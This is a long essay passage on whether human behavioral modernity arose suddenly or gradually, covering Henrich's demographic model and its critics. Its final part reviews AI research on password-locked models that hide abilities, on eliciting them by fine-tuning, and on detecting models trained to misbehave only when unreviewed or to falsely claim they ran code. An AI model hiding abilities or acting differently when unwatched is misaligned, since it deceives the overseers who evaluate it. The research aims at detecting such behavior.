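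Two East African sites cover the period in which Klein places his revolution. At Panga ya Saidi on the Kenyan coast, *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* found no radical change between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. People kept using old stoneworking methods alongside new ones, and innovations appeared and disappeared. At Kisese II in Tanzania, people were making ostrich eggshell beads and small stone blades with one blunted edge by 46,000 to 42,000 years ago. That agrees well with Klein's dates, but *Middle and Later Stone Age chronology of Kisese II rockshelter* puts the start of the wider change in stoneworking several thousand years later, between about 39,000 and 34,000 years ago.

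Some changes were abrupt. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* describes a switch to much smaller stone tools at Panga ya Saidi about 68,000 years ago, which lasted through all 15 later layers of occupation. People also began using finer stone then, but this does not explain the switch, because tools made from the same kinds of stone also shrank. This is good evidence against a purely gradual account, but it concerns a single trait, and the date is almost 20,000 years too early to fit Klein's account.

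### Whether "modernity" is a useful idea

Shea proposes studying how much the behavior of *Homo sapiens* varied instead of dividing the species into archaic and modern people. In American Scientist, he applied a standard list of five ways of working stone to East African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old, recording which ones people had used at each site. He found wide variety throughout, with neither a revolution nor a steady accumulation of new methods. He attributes this variety to people's different needs. Small stone inserts, for instance, suited people who had to switch quickly between hunting animals and harvesting grasses. Nobody explains differences between the stone tools of recent peoples by saying that some of those peoples are less evolved, and Shea sees no reason to treat earlier *Homo sapiens* differently.

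Shea, who makes stone tools himself, warns that they can mislead archaeologists. People today sometimes knock flakes off a pebble when they need a quick cutting edge, and the flakes can look just like those made by *Homo habilis*, an early human with a much smaller brain. This is a fair objection to Klein, but it also weakens Shea's own evidence, because if people with very different brains can leave the same tools, similar tools are poor evidence of similar capacities. Shea calls his list a crude instrument, and it leaves out beads, art and fishing, which are central to the dispute.

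Meneganzin and Currie want to keep the concept of behavioral modernity but abandon what they call "Rubicon expectations", the hope of finding one clear line that each population either crossed or did not. Archaeologists first drew up their lists of modern traits from European sites, so finds from elsewhere often matched the lists less well than European ones. Some researchers now use symbols as the only criterion, but Meneganzin and Currie object that this is circular if symbol use is defined as something only *Homo sapiens* does. Possible counterexamples include an engraved shell from Java, more than 400,000 years old, that researchers attribute to *Homo erectus*. Meneganzin and Currie think researchers still need to explain how scattered practices became stable enough for later generations to build on them.

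Sterelny and Hiscock call a community behaviorally modern when its way of life falls within the range known from recent foragers. This definition suits the question because it describes how a community lives, which can change without any change in its members' brains. Defined this way, the concept seems worth keeping.

### How a slow change can look sudden

Suppose one in every 2,000 objects people make is a bead, and 500 objects survive. The chance that at least one of these is a bead is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 22 percent. Now suppose their descendants make beads four times as often and ten times as many of their objects survive. The chance rises above 99.99 percent. Archaeologists would probably find no beads from the first period and would almost certainly find some from the second, even though beads had become only four times as common.

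The numbers are invented, but the archaeological record does have this problem, because older sites survive less often and early populations were probably small. Bone and antler also seldom last in the tropics, where many early humans lived.

Sterelny and Hiscock also consider the effort and materials that tools require. At most sites the most common tools are plain flakes of local stone, because they are easy to make, and complex tools are a small fraction of what people made. A new technique usually takes the most effort when only a few people have mastered it. Children get little practice with equipment that is too valuable to play with, and a few unlucky deaths can wipe out the skill. As people find easier methods and better ways to teach them, the tool becomes ordinary and starts to turn up everywhere.

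Missing evidence cannot fully explain the pattern. If age alone had made traces of modern behavior scarce, they would become steadily rarer further back in time, but in southern Africa they are more plentiful around 75,000 years ago than in the period that followed. Klein also notes that large, well-excavated African collections apparently as old as the Katanda points contain no shaped bone tools and no evidence of fishing. The absence of both from such large collections is good evidence that people there rarely made these tools or fished, though not that they were unable to.

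### Ways of life and innate ability

Sterelny and Hiscock argue mainly that human ways of life gradually became "decoupled" from what individuals could do by themselves, and increasingly depended on people's contacts, their existing tools and how their children learned. Recent societies live very differently despite having the same genetic potential, and Sterelny and Hiscock think this has been true to some degree since deep prehistory.

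Sterelny and Hiscock apply the argument even to people who lived before the Middle Stone Age. The period's basic techniques, such as preparing a stone core and attaching points to handles, all have rare earlier examples. Earlier people also learned to live in many parts of Eurasia and to hunt large animals at close range, which must have required knowledge built up over generations. Perhaps, then, they could already have made the later tools, but the techniques took too much effort and were too easily forgotten. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that the techniques may instead have been at the limit of these people's mental abilities. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a skill that only the ablest could learn would also be rare and easy to lose.

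Klein had rejected this kind of argument in 1995. He called it circular to say that a social or technological change released a capacity people had long had, because this leaves that change unexplained. Sterelny and Hiscock reply that cultural change can lead to further change through feedback. Glue made for one tool can be used on another, and string makes nets, snares, bows and boats possible. Better hunting gives children time to play and adults time to experiment. A hungry group could hardly risk developing the bow, because a poor bow is worse than a good javelin and a good bow takes much trial and error. Kinship, trade and shared rituals connect groups, which helps skills survive, and these connections are also products of culture. Feedback can therefore speed up slow change without a mutation. This answers much of Klein's objection, but it does not explain why change sped up when it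 did.

Sterelny and Hiscock think it almost certain that people 800,000 years ago had skills beyond the reach of the small-brained toolmakers of about 2.6 million years ago, and they are sure that *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals were more capable than their ancestors. They consider it possible, "perhaps even likely", that changes in the brain contributed to the inventions of the Middle Stone Age. People probably became better at combining information from different sources. More of the brain's growth took place after birth, when experience could shape it. They conclude only that social, demographic and environmental causes would be enough by themselves to explain the record. This does not show that innate ability stayed the same.

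### Telling an absent capacity from an unexpressed one

Most finds are consistent with both sudden change and slow accumulation, because either would leave few traces of modern behavior early on and more later. Klein can dismiss an isolated early bead as an intrusion from a younger layer, and his critics can attribute a layer without beads to poor preservation, small populations or people having no use for beads.

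A securely dated early find still proves that somebody had the necessary ability by that date, whereas a lack of finds leaves the question open. But the find proves only the ability that the object required. Someone who hung up a shell with a natural hole in it, for example, might not have been able to learn to make a bow.

Stronger evidence for an unexpressed capacity would come from a population that abandoned a practice and later resumed it. Some disappearances in southern Africa look like this, but we would need to know that the later people descended from the earlier ones. Jakobsson and colleagues found about 9,000 years of genetic continuity there, through several archaeological phases. However, their oldest DNA is about 60,000 years younger than the Still Bay tools, so it can't show who made them.

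The early separation of the southern Africans may be the best evidence for a very long latent period. Renfrew's argument from shared ancestry applied only as far back as the dispersal from Africa about 60,000 years ago. If southern Africans had been largely isolated for 150,000 years or more and still had every capacity other people had, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors had those capacities too. The argument fails if a few migrants brought in an important gene, if the capacity arose in the south and spread north, or if the two branches evolved it in parallel. Skulls from around the time of the split were still long and low, so brain shape may have changed separately in each branch.

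Evidence from Neanderthals could extend the test further back. If they made ornaments before they met modern humans, the capacity probably goes back to an ancestor of both species. Meneganzin and Currie cite several claims of early Neanderthal symbols, but researchers still dispute them, and the beads from Arcy-sur-Cure may be copies of modern human ornaments.

To show that the capacity was absent, we would need something like a genetic change that all living people share and people before the transition lacked, along with evidence that modern behavior depends on it. Nobody has found such a change. Even if there was none, the capacity might still have been absent if, as Sterelny and Hiscock think, growing up in a richer social world changes how people think. A child born 100,000 years ago could then have had the genes for a modern mind without developing one.

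## The demographic explanation and its mathematical model

In the demographic account, a skill lasts only where enough people learn from one another, and no change in the brain is needed. Powell and colleagues built their version on a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed to explain how an isolated population might lose its ancestors' skills.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines *N* people learning a skill such as net-making. Each person has a skill score, *z*, and in every generation all the learners try to copy the most skilled person they can see. Most end up worse than this expert, because watching someone make a net does not reveal everything the maker knows, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

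When learners copy an expert, alpha (*α*) is how far a typical learner falls short, and beta (*β*) is how much learners' scores vary. Henrich draws each learner's score from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. The curve peaks at the expert's score minus *α*. The long tail pulls the average 0.577*β* above the peak, so the average learner scores *α* − 0.577*β* below the expert.

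But the expert was well above average to begin with. If the scores of *N* people follow this curve, the best of them will on average be *β* ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the copying loss from this head start gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δ*z* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

For a skill with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1, the expert in a group of 1,000 people is about 6.91 points above average. The average learner falls 6.42 points short of the expert, so the next generation is 0.48 points better than the last. In a group of 400, the expert is only 5.99 points above average. The average learner still falls 6.42 points short, so average skill drops by 0.43 points, and it drops again in the next generation.

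The logarithm appears because, at very high skill levels, each extra *β* of skill makes a person about 2.7 times as rare, so a population has to be about 2.7 times as large before one can expect to find someone that good. Doubling the population always raises the expected highest skill by about 0.69*β*, whether it grows from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. An extra hundred people therefore matter much more in a small population than in a large one, where they make almost no difference.

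Average skill holds steady when Δ*z* is zero, which gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to pass on, and each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the required population by about 2.7.

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed (*N*\*) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners (*β* = 1) | Change per generation with 1,000 learners (*β* = 1) |
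|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the skill with a ratio of 7 but slowly lose the one with a ratio of 8. Henrich illustrates this with ratios of 7 and 9, but by his formula even 4,000 learners are slightly too few to maintain a skill with a ratio of 9. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a computer simulation, gives similar thresholds of about 639 learners for a ratio of 7 and 4,806 for a ratio of 9.

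Varied mistakes help in this model because a larger *β* makes it more likely that somebody will surpass the expert, whereas nobody will if everyone makes the same mistake. Henrich points out that gifted people in a small population could repeatedly reinvent a difficult skill without it spreading, because too few others would learn it well enough to keep it going. Archaeologists would probably find no trace of these inventions, so the ability behind them would stay hidden.

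### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. The rising sea cut them off between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. One estimate puts the population at about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and arrives at about 800 learners for any one skill. By his formula, that is enough for a ratio of 7 but not for a ratio of 8.

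Europeans recorded only about 24 kinds of Tasmanian tool, whereas people across the strait had hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at around the same time. Stone tools, presumably easier to learn to make, became somewhat finer. Henrich doubts that the climate explains the losses, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego had bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They also had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

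Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute much of this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that the points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. People who no longer made them still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made bark canoes, all of which look harder. If so, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Vaesen and colleagues consider the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along while swimming.

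It is also unclear whether Tasmanians ever fished. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing, since it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never taken it up. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* rejects his defense of the Tasmanian case and objects that models of this kind contradict what is known about hunter-gatherers elsewhere.

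In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a joint reply to their critics, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave Tasmania for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it. The mathematics doesn't depend on it, but Tasmania was supposed to be the clearest real example of a population losing complex skills because it had become too small, and the evidence is too uncertain for it to serve as one.

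### Many small groups instead of one large one

Early humans lived in scattered groups, so a model with a single pool of learners does not describe them well. Powell and colleagues simulated 100 groups over 100 generations. Each child learned first from a parent and then, if possible, from a more skilled adult. Some people moved between groups. Because chance affects the results, they ran each simulation 100 times and averaged the results.

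In one simulated world, groups were ten times as dense on one side as on the other (0.02 against 0.002). Skill was consistently higher on the denser side, even though people could cross between the two. In another world, density was uniform, but people on one side traveled ten times as far and ended up with more skill. Migrants bring skills that differ from the local ones, so learners have better people to copy, as they would in a larger group. The benefit was greatest for the hardest skills.

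Contact between groups can therefore substitute for population size. Once the simulated world had more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, but the amount of interaction between them still mattered. This fits Sterelny and Hiscock's emphasis on open networks. Later models also suggest that contact matters. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports that simulated camps could sustain complex practices even with few people, provided that they adopted practices from distant camps at least as fast as they lost their own. In the model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, proficiency jumped when people averaged about five contacts each, though the community then knew a narrower range of skills. A gradual increase in contact could thus produce a sudden change in what people made.

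### Comparing the model with the dates

Powell and colleagues then asked when each part of the world had enough people. They used Europe's population density 45,000 years ago, at the start of the Upper Paleolithic, as the threshold and estimated when other regions reached it. They could not calculate the threshold from the model because nobody knows *α* and *β* for prehistoric skills.

The population figures are estimated from the variety in living people's DNA. This method gives an "effective" population, which is usually much smaller than the number of people alive at the time. For Europe 45,000 years ago, the estimate is 2,905 people, or about one for every 3,000 square kilometers. The 95 percent interval runs from about 280 to nearly 16,000 people.

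| Region | When it reached Europe's density (years ago) | Archaeological evidence cited by Powell and colleagues (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 101,000 | modern traits at several sites, about 90,000 to 70,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | about 40,000 | Upper Paleolithic in western Asia, about 45,000 |
| Southern Asia | about 52,000 | modern traits, about 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | about 40,000 | first full Upper Paleolithic site, about 22,000 |

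The African date is the most striking success, since it puts the threshold shortly before the finds at Blombos and similar sites. But the match is loose. Europe's true density could have been a tenth of the estimate or five times as high, and either would change the dates for every other region. In southern Asia, people reached the required density more than 20,000 years before the evidence appears, and in northern and central Asia about 18,000 years before. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated these populations because they were divided into separate groups. Alternatively, there may have been enough people but too little contact between them.

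Powell and colleagues also use two standards in this comparison. In northern Asia they require the full set of Upper Paleolithic behaviors, but in sub-Saharan Africa they accept the first scattered traits. If scattered traits are enough, the shell beads from Morocco, more than 140,000 years old, appear about 100,000 years too early for North Africa. If only the full set counts, sub-Saharan Africa was about 60,000 years late.

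The disappearance of modern traits from southern Africa is a further problem. The theory predicts a fall in the African population between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, but the genetic estimates show none. Powell and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that DNA from a single part of the genome may not reveal a temporary collapse. They also point to a worsening climate and to signs that people abandoned some South African sites.

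Better genetic data have not strengthened the demographic explanation. Vaesen and colleagues cite a study of many parts of the genome in which Europe's population was at its lowest when the Upper Paleolithic began there, and Africa's was shrinking when modern traits appeared. Henrich and colleagues, who include all three researchers who wrote the 2009 paper, respond that these methods cannot separate the size of a population from how divided it is. A population split into isolated groups keeps more genetic variety and so looks larger, whereas in the cultural model isolation makes skills harder to keep. This is a good answer to the new estimates, but it also weakens the earlier ones used by Powell and colleagues. They relied on such estimates only where they thought people mixed freely, and it is hard to be confident of that for people who lived 100,000 years ago.

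Even if the dates fit perfectly, a demographic explanation would have to account for why populations stayed small for so long. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, who favor such an explanation, call the period "a great puzzle" in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009). Better tools should let more people survive, and more people should invent better tools, so population and technology should have driven each other's growth much earlier. Richerson and his colleagues suggest that good hunters repeatedly killed too much of their prey, and that their numbers and technology then collapsed. That could explain why complex tools appeared and disappeared in Africa.

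### Whether people learn from the best

Henrich assumes that every learner can identify and learn from the most skilled person. This is unrealistic, but he chose it because it makes skill loss less likely in the model. If a population loses a skill even when everyone copies the best person, it will surely lose that skill when people choose worse teachers.

The same kind of assumption makes it easier for Powell and colleagues to explain a gain. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, reran their model with other ways of choosing a teacher. Population size made almost no difference when learners chose at random, except in very small populations, and none when they followed the most common practice. Even under Powell and colleagues' own rule, adding people beyond about 250 brought little benefit. Henrich's result was more robust and still held when Vaesen replaced the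 Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution.

Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and they found no link between population size and skill when children copy only a parent. Henrich and colleagues think these studies miss a later stage of learning, when people improve on what their parents taught them by copying someone better. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Among the Khanty of Siberia, sons take over their fathers' ski designs and then add features they have invented or copied from others. In the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos differed from their parents', although people reported learning them at home.

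This evidence makes it reasonable to assume that people copy experts at least some of the time. Henrich had already worked out what happens if they do so only a fraction *p* of the time and copy their parents otherwise:

Δ*z* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the population needed to keep it is the same. But Δ*z* is zero when *p* is zero, which amounts to assuming that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, hardly anyone but the expert's own pupils would have a chance of surpassing the expert. If one learner in ten studied under the expert, the population would then have to be roughly ten times as large.

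A large population can have other advantages that do not depend on finding the best teacher. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* explains that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that a tool is less likely to die out when many people know how to make it. Henrich and colleagues cite a model in which larger populations keep more separate traits even when people copy at random. This argument is simpler and safer than Henrich's, but it only explains why a large population has more kinds of tools, not why its members can produce tools that are more difficult to make.

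### What makes a skill complex

In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. Archaeologists more often measure complexity by counting the parts of a tool or the different tools in use. The economist Herbert Simon defined it by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size mattered much less in a model based on Simon's definition. Henrich and colleagues answer that population size still mattered in that model when learners copied the best person, so the real disagreement is about how people choose whom to copy.

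In practice, nobody can measure *α* and *β* for an ancient skill. Small errors matter, because an *α*/*β* ratio of 7 requires about 616 learners and a ratio of 9 requires about 4,550. Almost any population could be large enough or too small, depending on the assumed ratio. Henrich and colleagues cite one estimate from living people, a study of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that was new to them. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and the estimated values suggested that people could lose the technique if their instructors were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost it after European contact, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from an old museum piece.

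Vaesen and colleagues also question whether declining skill would make people give up a tool. Suppose a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catches 90. It could practice more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch, especially if it has fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are all or nothing, since a hunter who cannot make a bowstring has no use for a bow. Each side is probably right about some tools, since nets may get worse gradually while bows disappear.

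### Evidence from living societies

If the theory is right, larger populations should have more complex tools. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found this pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders. The evidence is weaker for hunter-gatherers, who are the better comparison for people of the Middle Stone Age. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause. Two found that population size mattered. In four of the other six, only environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out, was associated with complex tools.

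Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six studies use the same or very similar data, and that one tested nothing. They also say that Vaesen and colleagues left out eight supportive studies, on subjects such as languages and rates of invention in cities. Their main objection is that the negative studies counted the members of each group, while the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A band of 50 people who often meet their neighbors may belong to a pool of thousands.

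This point is fair and follows directly from the model, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the group had more or fewer contacts than they thought. To avoid this, they would have to measure contact in advance, and it is not obvious what they should measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that the relevant population size depends on how a trait spreads. When many people learn from one person, for example, it can be far smaller than the headcount. Henrich and colleagues cite a version of the model that separates the number of people each learner can observe from the total population, and both mattered.

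### Experiments on group size and contact

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who can see whose work. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students and reported that larger groups developed more complex tools. Every group had seen how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Henrich and colleagues write that small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

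Other results are also mixed. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that larger groups did better among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles, and Henrich and colleagues cite a similar result for knot-tying. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, where people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants, the planes flew farther over successive generations only when each person learned from one. Those who learned from more people had access to better planes but did not benefit, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Henrich's model, however, assumes that learners can always recognize the best example and make use of it.

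Skills are also easier to copy when learners have more information about what an expert did. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who saw exactly which resources went into an item could easily reproduce it, while those with partial information had to work out the missing combinations. In Henrich's terms, fuller information lowers *α*, so a smaller group can keep the skill.

More contact between people does not always increase cultural accumulation. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked students to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part in groups of six, and that the best cures depended on two separate intermediate discoveries. In fully connected groups, everyone could always see everyone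 else's results, while in partly connected groups, people could see only those of a smaller subset. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58 percent of people in the partly connected groups found the most complex cures, but nobody in the fully connected groups did.

A likely reason is that people who can see everyone's solutions soon copy the same promising one and stop exploring others. Subgroups that work apart for a while may make different discoveries, which they can combine when they later come into contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise conclude that populations accumulate the most culture when they are neither fully connected nor too fragmented. There may be no ideal arrangement, though, for people or for teams of AI agents. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* reports that the best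 network in some conditions can be the worst in others, and that chance matters as much as the network's shape.

Henrich's equation cannot reproduce this result, because in it a larger pool of learners is always better. The experiments show that group size and contact can affect what a group learns. They are much weaker evidence about prehistory, since the groups were far smaller than the hundreds or thousands of learners in Henrich's thresholds and the tasks were much simpler than making a bow.

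### What the model assumes about the brain

Henrich assumes that all human populations have the same mental abilities. The assumption is sensible for his purpose, which was to show that Tasmanians could have lost skills without being less intelligent than other people. Powell and colleagues make the same assumption about everyone since the first anatomically modern humans. They show that a delay of 100,000 years could occur even if the capacity existed from the start, but they do not show that it did. They acknowledge that their model does not explain the mental changes that made complex inventions possible.

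The equation is as compatible with a change in the brain as with a change in population size. *α* and *β* depend partly on how hard the skill is and partly on how well people learn. Suppose a population of 1,000 cannot keep a skill whose ratio of *α* to *β* is 8, which requires about 1,674 learners. The population could keep the skill if it doubled in size, or if a genetic change made people better at imitation and lowered the ratio to 7, which requires only about 616. In both cases, archaeologists would find that a once-rare tool had become common. Vaesen adds that picking out the best teacher may itself be an ability that had to evolve. If it evolved late, Powell and colleagues' explanation would depend on the kind of mental change they hoped to do without.

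Even if the model is right and the brain did not change, early people had only the capacity to learn such skills, just as people have the capacity to learn to read. Someone born into a group too small to sustain bow-making would have needed a skilled bowmaker to copy, and that bowmaker's skill would have taken many generations of learners to develop.

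## Whether extra training reveals an ability or teaches it

AI researchers can run experiments that are impossible with prehistoric humans. They can give a model an ability, hide it, and see which methods find it. This is similar to teaching a prehistoric band to make bows and then checking whether excavators would notice. They can also make exact copies of a model, train each copy differently, and compare the results, which is similar to raising a child born 100,000 years ago in a modern school.

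### Abilities locked behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to plant a hidden ability in a model. The researchers trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming version, the capable model had about 7 billion parameters and the model it imitated had about 1 billion, so without the password it appeared to be a poor programmer. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared its new score with its score with the password.

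For tasks with long answers, such as programming and math, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Explaining what was wrong with faulty code was the only task where the model, after training on good examples, still scored clearly lower than it did with the password.

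Fine-tuning also unlocked abilities that the examples did not cover. In a model locked on both programming and math, examples from one subject usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. Programming examples could hardly have taught the model the missing math, so this is good evidence that the training removed the lock rather than rebuilding the skill. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning can loosen a lock a little.

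Poor examples were much less useful, even in large numbers. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples.

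If there are no good examples to train on but a program can check answers, researchers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It worked less well in math, where the model was imitating a very weak one and so produced few good solutions to reward.

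### Hidden on purpose and hidden by accident

An ability locked behind a password is probably easier to recover than one that happens to be hidden. The lock can depend only on whether the password is present, while an ordinary model's behavior may depend on its context in far more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the model to be especially good at most of the tasks before locking it, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. And the weak answers were attempts to imitate good ones, so reinforcement learning had something to improve.

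They tested part of this concern with very small networks that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Networks locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards. All of them unlocked, and the number of examples needed was still small.

An elicitation method that fails to bring out a planted ability therefore deserves little trust, but even a method that succeeds may miss abilities that nobody planted. The experiments also don't cover developers who deliberately hide what a model can do, for example by building it so that fine-tuning ruins it.

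### Training a handful of parameters

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether an ability is there. One way to investigate is to limit how many parameters the extra training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a model's scores before and after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

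*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for making even smaller changes. Each trained parameter works like a dial that shifts many of the model's weights at once, in a fixed pattern. The patterns come from the existing weights and from random numbers, so they contain no new information about math. The researchers used reinforcement learning on math problems to set 13 dials for a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and its average score on six math tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training every parameter instead raised the score to 55.2 percent, so the 13 dials achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

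Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each come to 208 bits, the storage needed for 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to explain how to solve algebra problems. Almost everything the model needed must already have been in its weights, and training the thirteen numbers could only select a better way of using it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers, which other researchers have found to improve math scores.

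Imitating written solutions worked much less well than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. On simple word problems, training 13 parameters gave a score of 91 percent with reinforcement learning and 83 percent with imitation. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. A written solution contains far more information, much of it about wording and layout, and training does not separate the parts that matter from the rest. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the size of the gain from training, because the paper gives the model's starting score on these problems as 76 percent in one place and 88.2 percent in another.

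A change this small is strong evidence that the ability was already present, but the inference can fail because sometimes the model lacks only a few bits. A navigator who doesn't know the compass bearing of a harbor cannot sail there in fog, even if he has every other skill he needs, and nine bits are enough to pick out one of 360 bearings. Similarly, a model might have every step of a dangerous procedure except one, which a small change could supply.

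The amount of information can also look small because it is an average. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a rule makes the right answer much easier to predict but applies to only a few questions, so it barely changes the average. If the rule saves 10 bits on one question in a thousand, the average saving is only 0.01 bits per question. Training could therefore appear to teach a model almost nothing even when it teaches the model something new and important about those rare questions.

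Alternatively, the model may already have found the right answers but given them in the wrong form. Training a few parameters could then correct the form and close much of the gap, but the share of the gap closed would not measure how much of an ability the training had revealed or taught.

The model may also have memorized the problems. Morris and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance. They mention evidence that Qwen's main training may have included similar problems. Familiarity with the test would have been present before the extra training, but it is not the general reasoning skill the test is supposed to measure.

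*Bits That Count* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It uses excess description length to measure what models learned in fine-tuning, and its controlled experiments link the amount of information a model needs to whether it already had relevant knowledge. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of a model's best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. This supports the general rule, but the exceptions remain because a tester examining an unfamiliar model cannot control what it learned before.

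### Comparing how fast models learn

Fast learning is weak evidence by itself that a model already had an ability, since some things are easy for any model to learn. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared misbehaving models with controls. They trained five models to misbehave only when their standing instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies. One left out obvious dangers, for example, and another agreed with faulty reasoning. For each, they also trained a control from the same original model to behave well whatever its instructions indicated about review. Ten prompting tricks failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls.

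The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behavior, but let training change only a random fraction of the parameters. In most cases, the model that already had the behavior took it up faster than its control, and the difference was greatest when that fraction was between 3 and 10 percent. Neither model learned much when too few parameters could change, and the difference disappeared when all of them could, because both models learned the behavior.

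Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run a piece of code. An earlier large search had found prompts that brought this out, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They fine-tuned the model on all three behaviors, changing 5 percent of the trainable parameters. The false claims reached 64 percent of the level produced by training all of them, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero. This comparison is not entirely fair, because developers may have trained the model specifically to avoid anger and drug advice, which would make those behaviors harder to learn. A test on Google's Gemma avoids that problem. Training 5 percent of the parameters was enough for Gemma to learn to express apparent distress, which it already does in some long conversations, but it needed at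 least 25 percent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence.

All these models were capable of the behavior from the start, so the experiments measure a tendency rather than an ability. The same kind of comparison might work for abilities, but a tester would have to suspect the right ability and have a similar model known to lack it. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often their method raises a false alarm or misses something. The method also does not reveal which prompt would bring the behavior out.

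### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

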